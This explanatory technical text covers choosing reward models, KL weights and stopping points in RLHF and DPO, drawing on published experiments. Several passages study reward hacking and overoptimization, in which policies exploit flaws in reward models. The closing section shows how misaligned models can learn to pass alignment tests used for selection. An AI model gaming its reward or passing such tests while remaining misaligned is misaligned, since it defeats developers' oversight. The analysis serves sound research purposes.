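In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. They measured error against another model's scores, and noise in those scores is indistinguishable from an error the whole ensemble shares, so the true number may be somewhat higher than 1.5.

### Choosing between reward models

A developer with several candidate reward models would usually keep the one with the highest preference accuracy. When their accuracies differ by less than a point, however, accuracy is a poor guide to which responses the policy will learn to produce. The developer can look for problems that accuracy misses by having all the candidates score outputs from a partly trained policy and measuring where they disagree, since these problems may not appear on ordinary responses. Human annotators can then judge the responses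 on which the candidates differ most, and the developer can keep the candidate that best matches those judgements, or keep several as an ensemble.

Agreement among reward models doesn't prove that their scores are correct, so developers need a separate check. An easy one is to track simple properties of the policy's outputs, such as length, format and copying, and look for values far outside the range in the preference data. This comparison exposed the lists and the long summaries. It works only for properties that someone thinks to measure, so people also need to read some of the responses that every candidate reward model scores highly.

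A developer who uses another language model for this instead could easily make opposite choices of reward model for open-ended conversation, depending on which language model is the judge. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

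## Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy it trains

A reward model may need to rank stored pairs correctly, pick the best of n responses from a policy, or guide that policy through reinforcement learning. Preference accuracy measures only the first. Like accuracy, best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it keeps changing the responses that the reward model has to score. As we would expect from these differences, accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

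### Accuracy and best-of-n sampling

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both uses with the same reward models. They trained ten from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of stored preferences, and the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved with it:

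$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized with the true reward. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

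The reward model's accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when it was measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, pairs of an excellent and a middling response were the most predictive, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high scores.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of best-of-n. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from a Tülu 3 model to each prompt, with prompts taken from seven other benchmarks. The average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen responses.

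This is strong evidence that accuracy separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-n. But the 113 models covered a wide range of scores, so the correlation is little evidence about how candidates within a point of each other would compare. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many right that it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked.

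### How a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. They prove that this is not true of reinforcement learning, where the reward model also needs to give the policy's responses clearly different scores. They measure this by reward variance. For a policy $\pi_\theta$, a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r$, it is

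$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

or half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a variance close to zero.

The reason that low variance slows learning is visible in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, whose gradient is zero at the start, the gradient for one prompt is

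$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Training makes responses more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. If all the likely responses score about the same, every term is nearly zero and the objective is flat.

Razin and colleagues show that when variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction, showing that for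 a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, the expected improvement in reward on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

Consider two reward models that score four possible responses to one prompt. Both use the full range from −1 to 1.

| Response | True quality | Chance that the policy gives it | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
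| Fair | 0.5 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0 | 40% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | Almost 0% | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Reward model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while reward model 2 ranks the poor response above the fair one. But most of reward model 1's range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy almost never writes gibberish. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, its true quality initially rises at the rate

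$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $q$ is true quality and $\bar q$ is its average under the policy.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.00006 | 0.14 |
| Initial rate of improvement in true quality | 0.0008 | 0.018 |
| Average true quality of the best of four responses | 0.78 | 0.60 |

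The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 20 times faster at first, yet does worse at best-of-four sampling. A higher learning rate would speed up training with reward model 1, but it could make the updates on other prompts too large. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores within each group of responses. This helps if the small differences are real, but it also magnifies any noise in them.

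### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a public reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of stored pairs and pairs of the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table gives accuracy in percent.

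| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on stored pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0 | 66.0 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 65.6 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 64.0 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4 | 61.6 | 0.44 |
| 0% | 76.2 | 58.7 | 0.31 |
| Compressed true reward | 100 | 100 | 0.11 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation is not typical.

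The five ordinary reward models are more relevant to model selection. A developer who compared them on stored pairs would choose the one trained only on stored pairs, which had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on stored pairs but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

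High variance also carries risks. Some imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did in the first few passes, but with longer training their gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward while changing the starting policy less.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both problems in a full training pipeline. When the reward model graded responses one at a time, it squeezed each group's scores into about a quarter of the available range. When the rewards were based on how strongly it preferred one response to another, the scores spread too far, and tiny or non-existent differences produced nearly maximal rewards. The developers got better results by having it compare each response with a reference answer and choose one of five levels.

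### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. A reward model that distinguishes mainly between polite and rude answers could improve a policy that is often rude, but it would give nearly equal scores to everything a consistently polite policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that there are pairs of reward models in which each model improves some starting policies quickly and others arbitrarily slowly.

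They also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in true reward.

Malik and colleagues found this dependence in practice when they used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO. The table shows five of them, all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their values can be compared only within each column.

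| Model from which the reward model started | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, from 54.1. PPO worked less well when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Lineage here includes later stages of training, since Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 descend from the same pretrained model. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also hurt, though less. Changing β did not remove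 the gap. Malik and colleagues did not establish its cause, but found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model they started from.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and policy quality is 0.72. Without three very weak reward models trained on reversed preferences, it is −0.72. The sign changes because most of the remaining models with the highest scores don't match the policy in lineage or prompts.

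Nine of the reward models had the right lineage and prompts and were not deliberately weakened. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Large differences in benchmark accuracy can therefore make almost no difference to the policy. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so part of this small spread may be luck.

### Errors that don't affect training

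Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some errors hardly affect learning. Suppose a policy's average score on a prompt is 0.3, and the reward model gives 0.1 to a better response and 0.2 to a worse one. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training will generally make both responses less likely. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives also has little effect.

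Some errors in a reward model can help the policy it trains. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy whose best response had a reward of 1, a more common but mediocre response had 0.8, and all others had −1. With the correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When they wrongly scored that response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

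Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy so that it ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations remained below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the policy's own training prompts did.

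### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a rationale before choosing the better of two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in two separate runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The policy earned a reward of 1 when the reward model preferred its response to a reference response, and −1 otherwise. Its reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but its quality collapsed with RRM-32B.

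Accuracy gave no warning of this, as the first three rows of the table show. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Correct verdicts with a faulty rationale, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| Correct verdicts with a faulty rationale, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
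| Correct verdicts with a faulty rationale, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The last three rows measure what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but gives as its reason that the reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists instead of being kind.

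The check on rationales has three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale for each pair, from the known label or from human reviewers' comments.
2. Gemini then identifies the facts in that rationale that decide the comparison, such as a calculation error in one response.
3. It checks whether the reward model's rationale mentions those facts, and marks the rationale as faulty if not.

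The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale. Its correlation with policy quality was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

That contrast depends heavily on the one collapsed run. If we recalculate from the six policies other than RRM-32B's, accuracy has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with policy quality, and the fidelity score 0.81 to 0.92. The fidelity score still does better, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. However, a collapse is the outcome developers most need to predict. Part of the difference could also arise because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy.

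Gemini wrote the reference rationales and also judged the reward models' rationales against them, which may favor reward models that reason as it does. Its judgements agreed well with people's (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but the comparison covered only 53 examples. A sound rationale also doesn't prove that the reward model reached its verdict for that reason.

Training on rationales did help. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further in two ways, rewarding either all correct verdicts or only those with sound rationales. Rewarding all correct verdicts raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5% but increased spurious correctness to 46.9%, and the policy trained with that reward model averaged 59.4. With the stricter reward, spurious correctness fell to 29.2% and the policy averaged 61.7.

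### Choosing with only a few training runs

The studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts reinforcement learning results largely because they compared different kinds of reward model. Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, and accuracy was a fairly good predictor. It failed as a predictor when the models also differed in lineage, training prompts, score spread or reliance on superficial features. Higher accuracy can still accompany better results in every use. In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.0% to 75.8% by changing its training, and also reported better best-of-n results and better policies.

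For best-of-n sampling, developers can reasonably choose the most accurate reward model, and can check the choice with little compute because no policy needs training. For reinforcement learning, they should use accuracy to discard clearly bad candidates, preferably measuring it on the prompts they will train on. After that, a few points of accuracy matter less than whether the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model within their own pipeline instead of using the finished model.

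Developers can also sample responses from the starting policy, put the remaining candidates' scores on a common scale, and measure each candidate's reward variance. This takes far less compute than a training run. Very low variance is a reason to drop a candidate or change how it scores responses, but high variance is not a reason to choose it. If the candidates write rationales, developers can read some of those given for correct verdicts to check whether the reasons are sound.

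The few full runs are best used on candidates that differ substantially, for example in their training data, because the three most accurate may share the same fault. Developers need to judge the resulting policies with something other than the reward model used to train them, since in Lai and colleagues' experiment the reward rose even as the policy collapsed. Very short trial runs can also mislead, because they favor reward models that improve the policy quickly at first. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the policy trained with the first recipe peaked early on a held-out comparison and then collapsed as it exploited its reward model, so a trial that ended at the peak would have missed the failure.

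## Choosing β and the stopping point

Once developers have a reward model, they have to decide how hard to optimize against it. They control this mainly through β, the weight on the KL penalty, and the point at which they stop training. If training reached its exact optimum, held-out preference accuracy would be the same for every β, so it could not guide the choice of β, although it seems a natural score for choosing both.

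### Why accuracy cannot choose β at the optimum

The exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective is, as before, a policy $\pi_\beta(y|x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. To recover the policy's ranking of two responses, compare how far training has raised each one above its reference probability. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} = \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

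Since β is positive, it changes the size of this margin but never its sign, so the ranking of each pair and the overall accuracy are the same for every β. In reinforcement learning, developers measure the reward model's accuracy before they choose β, so β can't affect it. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy serves as the reward model. The DPO loss multiplies the margin by β, which recovers the difference in reward, so at the exact optimum the validation loss doesn't depend on β either.

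The policies can differ a lot. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The first two rewards are correct, but the third response's true reward is −1.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
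| β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

At β = 1 the policy gives the bad response about 6% of the time and is still better than the reference model, but at β = 0.25 it gives that response 84% of the time. Suppose developers draw held-out pairs of different responses from the reference model, and annotators always prefer the better one. The bad response appears in only 11% of these pairs, so accuracy is 89% for all three values of β.

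Some developers rank responses by the policy's raw probabilities instead of by the change from the reference model. Accuracy measured this way does depend on β, but in this example it is highest at the worst value. At β = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy still wrongly gives response 1 a higher probability than response 2, and its accuracy is 11%. At β = 0.25, it ranks that common pair correctly, and its accuracy is 89%.

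### What finite training changes

In practice, training stops before it reaches the exact optimum. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, use a similar exact solution for a family of methods that includes DPO, and treat it as an empirical question whether their results hold under a limited training budget.

One reason to expect accuracy to differ between values of β is that a smaller β requires larger margins to fit the same preferences. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero. If the annotators' choices imply a reward difference of 1, the margin in log-probabilities has to reach 1 when β is 1, but 100 when β is 0.01. After the same number of steps, two runs can therefore have reached very different fractions of the required margin and rank different pairs correctly.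 The resulting difference in accuracy partly reflects how much each run has learned so far, and it doesn't show which policy gives better responses.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives a small example of this mismatch. In one DPO run, validation loss was lowest and accuracy highest after one epoch. The researchers kept that checkpoint, although the one from half an epoch earlier had a slightly higher reward on validation prompts. They suspect that the most accurate checkpoint did not have the highest reward because training had not found the exact minimum.

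### How true reward rises and falls

The table above shows true reward rising and then falling as optimization gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this pattern carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward, much like the gold model in Coste and colleagues' experiments. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models.

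Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling it followed $d(a - bd)$, with different values of $a$ and $b$. (Gao and colleagues call these coefficients α and β, but their β is not the KL weight.) The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly errors in the reward model eat into them. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the true reward is $b$ times $d$.

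Take $a = 1$, with $b = 0.4$ for the true reward and $b = 0.2$ for the learned reward.

| $d$ | KL divergence in nats | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 | 6.9 |

True reward peaks near $d = 4.5$ and is below its starting value by $d = 15$, while the learned reward is still rising. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest learned reward will keep the last one in the table, which is the worst. Scoring the checkpoints on held-out prompts doesn't help, because the errors are in the reward model. Ensembles of reward models can delay the fall in true reward, but developers still have to choose a stopping point.

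The peak is fairly flat. With these numbers, true reward stays within 10% of its maximum from about $d = 2.7$ to $d = 6.5$, a nearly sixfold range of KL divergence. Developers can therefore choose the stopping point approximately, but they need a measure that falls when true reward falls.

The learned-reward column is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues could not fit learned rewards satisfactorily with this formula. The formula probably also fails for true reward near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a harder test, since they proposed it using up to 1,000 samples and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

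Varying the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not its true reward at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. If this holds generally, β and the number of steps are two ways of choosing a point on the same curve of true reward against distance, though the researchers warn that the result could be sensitive to other hyperparameters. They used no KL penalty in their other experiments.

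Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. This counts in favour of in-distribution validation. But a single model defined the true reward, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so the result doesn't cover biases in human labels.

More preference data should allow developers to optimize further, though not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed true rewards, using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

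$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Spending more KL than the logarithm allows cannot raise the limit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about 6 more nats.

In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the labels, the best true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model). For that model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$). Developers can't get a number to use from the theory, because nobody knows $p$. The experiments also used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL budget chosen for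 one method doesn't apply to the other.

### The same pattern in direct preference optimization

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their DPO runs and asked whether overoptimization was the cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem is common. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

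Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted them well. Runs with a small β peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A developer who trained for one full epoch, a common default, would have passed the peak long before the end. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

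Validation scores barely predicted win rate. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with it. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and among IPO models of the same size there was no visible correlation. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did. The exact calculation had shown that accuracy does not depend on β, and these results suggest that it is also a poor guide to real, imperfectly trained policies.

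Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to underspecification. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B twice and disagree, and nobody judges response C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B and one that gives C 98% and the others 1% each both reach this minimum. The preference data provide no basis for choosing between them. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses absent from the data.

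### β, learning rate and stopping time together

A small β, a high learning rate and a long run can all move a policy further from its reference model, so the best value of one depends on the others. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes trying seven values of β at a single learning rate, then four learning rates for the two best settings. This takes little compute, but it could discard a value of β that would have done well at another learning rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes a more thorough search over at least six values of β, in most cases with several learning rates for each. The researchers kept the best learning rate for each β and plotted win rate against KL divergence, which shows how far a policy had to move for each improvement.

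Mahadik and colleagues varied β and learning rate together in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and evaluated checkpoints during training. On their main preference dataset, the best overall setting used β = 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value they tried, so the optimum could be lower. When they repeated a grid of nine settings on another preference dataset, the best setting from the first dataset was the worst of the nine for the two largest models.

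Because the DPO loss depends on β, they also compared learning rates at a fixed β. The rank correlation between low validation loss and overall benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes, so lower loss tended to go with better scores at some sizes and worse scores at others.

Short runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, picking the top setting at that point would have selected the one that finished best, whereas copying the best setting from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given the worst result of the nine.

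This is compatible with the 2024 finding that some runs peak after a quarter of the data, because a ranking can stay much the same while several of the runs decline. But a developer who ranks settings early and then trains the winner to the end could release a model that was better at the 30% mark. It is safer to treat every saved checkpoint as a candidate and to compare settings at their best checkpoints. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so small differences between settings could be luck.

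### What published pipelines select on

Recipes often report β without much explanation of how developers chose it, and its values can't be compared directly across methods. *Tulu 3* reports β = 5 for DPO and tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. The scales differ because this version of DPO divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response. For a response of 250 tokens, a β of 5 corresponds to 0.02 in the ordinary loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes testing three values of β and three learning rates in pilot runs, then choosing the values used in earlier recipes.

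Preference accuracy and validation loss are the easiest criteria to compute, since they need no new responses. They can reveal that a run has failed to learn from the preference data. They don't measure errors on responses outside the stored pairs, which are the errors that a small β magnifies.

The average learned reward on validation prompts is measured on new responses from the model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) kept the reinforcement learning checkpoint with the highest validation reward for dialogue, and the one that solved the most validation problems for programming. The programming score is hard to raise without writing correct programs, at least if the tests are good. The dialogue score is the learned reward, which can keep rising after the quality of the responses has peaked.

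The reward margin, the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses, has a similar weakness. At the exact optimum the log-probability margin is proportional to 1/β, so choosing the largest margin means choosing the smallest β. The reward margin works better as a measure of how far optimization has gone. *RePO* (2025) uses its average during training for this purpose, in place of KL divergence, and reports that Gao and colleagues' formula describes how win rates change with the margin.

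Judged win rates can fall when the policy's responses get worse, which makes them the most useful of these criteria for finding the peak. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) used win rate to tune a parameter it introduced, with β fixed at 0.1. One method's win rates ranged from 2.4% to 23.5%, a clear difference, but the best two settings were only 3.9 points apart, with standard errors of about 1.4 points each. The best values differed for another model family.

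A win rate also depends on the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 47% of the time with a simple prompt, and 54% with a prompt that also asked for conciseness. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Two judges can still rank settings similarly. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, two judges' rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for every model except the smallest, where the correlation was −0.27.

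Developers can also average scores across several benchmarks. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) did this to choose β and learning rate, using evaluations separate from those it reported. The choice of benchmarks can affect the result. For Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was only one-fifth of the best rate for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. None of these criteria measures safety unless developers include prompts that test it.

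### Trying many values of β with one trained model

Developers can estimate the effect of β on such prompts without training a new policy for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the exact solution and show that the optimal policy for $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

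In the example with three responses, setting $\lambda = 4$ turns the policy for β = 1 into the policy for β = 0.25. For a real model, the researchers apply the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation. At each step they multiply the trained model's logits (its scores for possible next tokens) by $\lambda$ and add the reference model's logits multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Generating text this way takes twice the computation, so they suggest using it to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those values. This method can't show what would happen if training ran for longer.

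When asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter model gave instructions with $\lambda = 0$, which is the reference model alone. With $\lambda = 1/6$ it expressed disapproval of crime but still gave a general overview. With $\lambda = 1$ it advised strongly against it, and with $\lambda = 10$ its warnings became incoherent. This is a single prompt, but it shows that a large β is not always the cautious choice, because although it limits the damage from errors in the reward, it also preserves whatever unsafe behaviour the reference model already had.

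## Using alignment tests to choose between models

Validation loss, task accuracy and learned reward all leave out some of the behaviour developers want from an aligned model. Developers can therefore run alignment tests on every candidate and keep the one that does best, as when they stop a run early to avoid emergent misalignment. Even with a good test, the benefit can be large or close to zero, depending on how they produced the candidates and what else they have used the test for.

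### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of the ideas work. They have a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If they train 1,000 models from randomly chosen ideas, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the rate before testing. Since 18% of models pass, developers need to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

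Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

Suppose developers instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. A misaligned model that fails may need only a small change in its weights to pass, and training is likely to make that change before it makes the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, and a passing model still has a 10% chance of being aligned. The 10% rests on an intuition about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

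Ordinary model selection lies between these two cases. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. They can overfit a test this way, but much more slowly than by training on it.

The benefit also depends on the starting odds and the quality of the test. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining tests helps if their errors are independent, because the likelihood ratios multiply. If two independent tests are each right 90% of the time, passing both would raise the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 90%.

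### Candidates that share the same fault

The calculation treats each model as an independent draw from the list of ideas, but ten seeds of one recipe count as only one idea. Suppose a recipe has a 10% chance of producing only aligned models and a 90% chance of producing only misaligned ones, and the test errs independently on each model. If the first model passes, it is aligned with probability 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the probability that the second is aligned is 10%, the same as before any testing. If two models fail and the third passes, the probability that the third is aligned is 1.2%.

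Developers who keep training models with this recipe until one passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test. If the recipe is bad, 20 tries give them an 88% chance of at least one pass.

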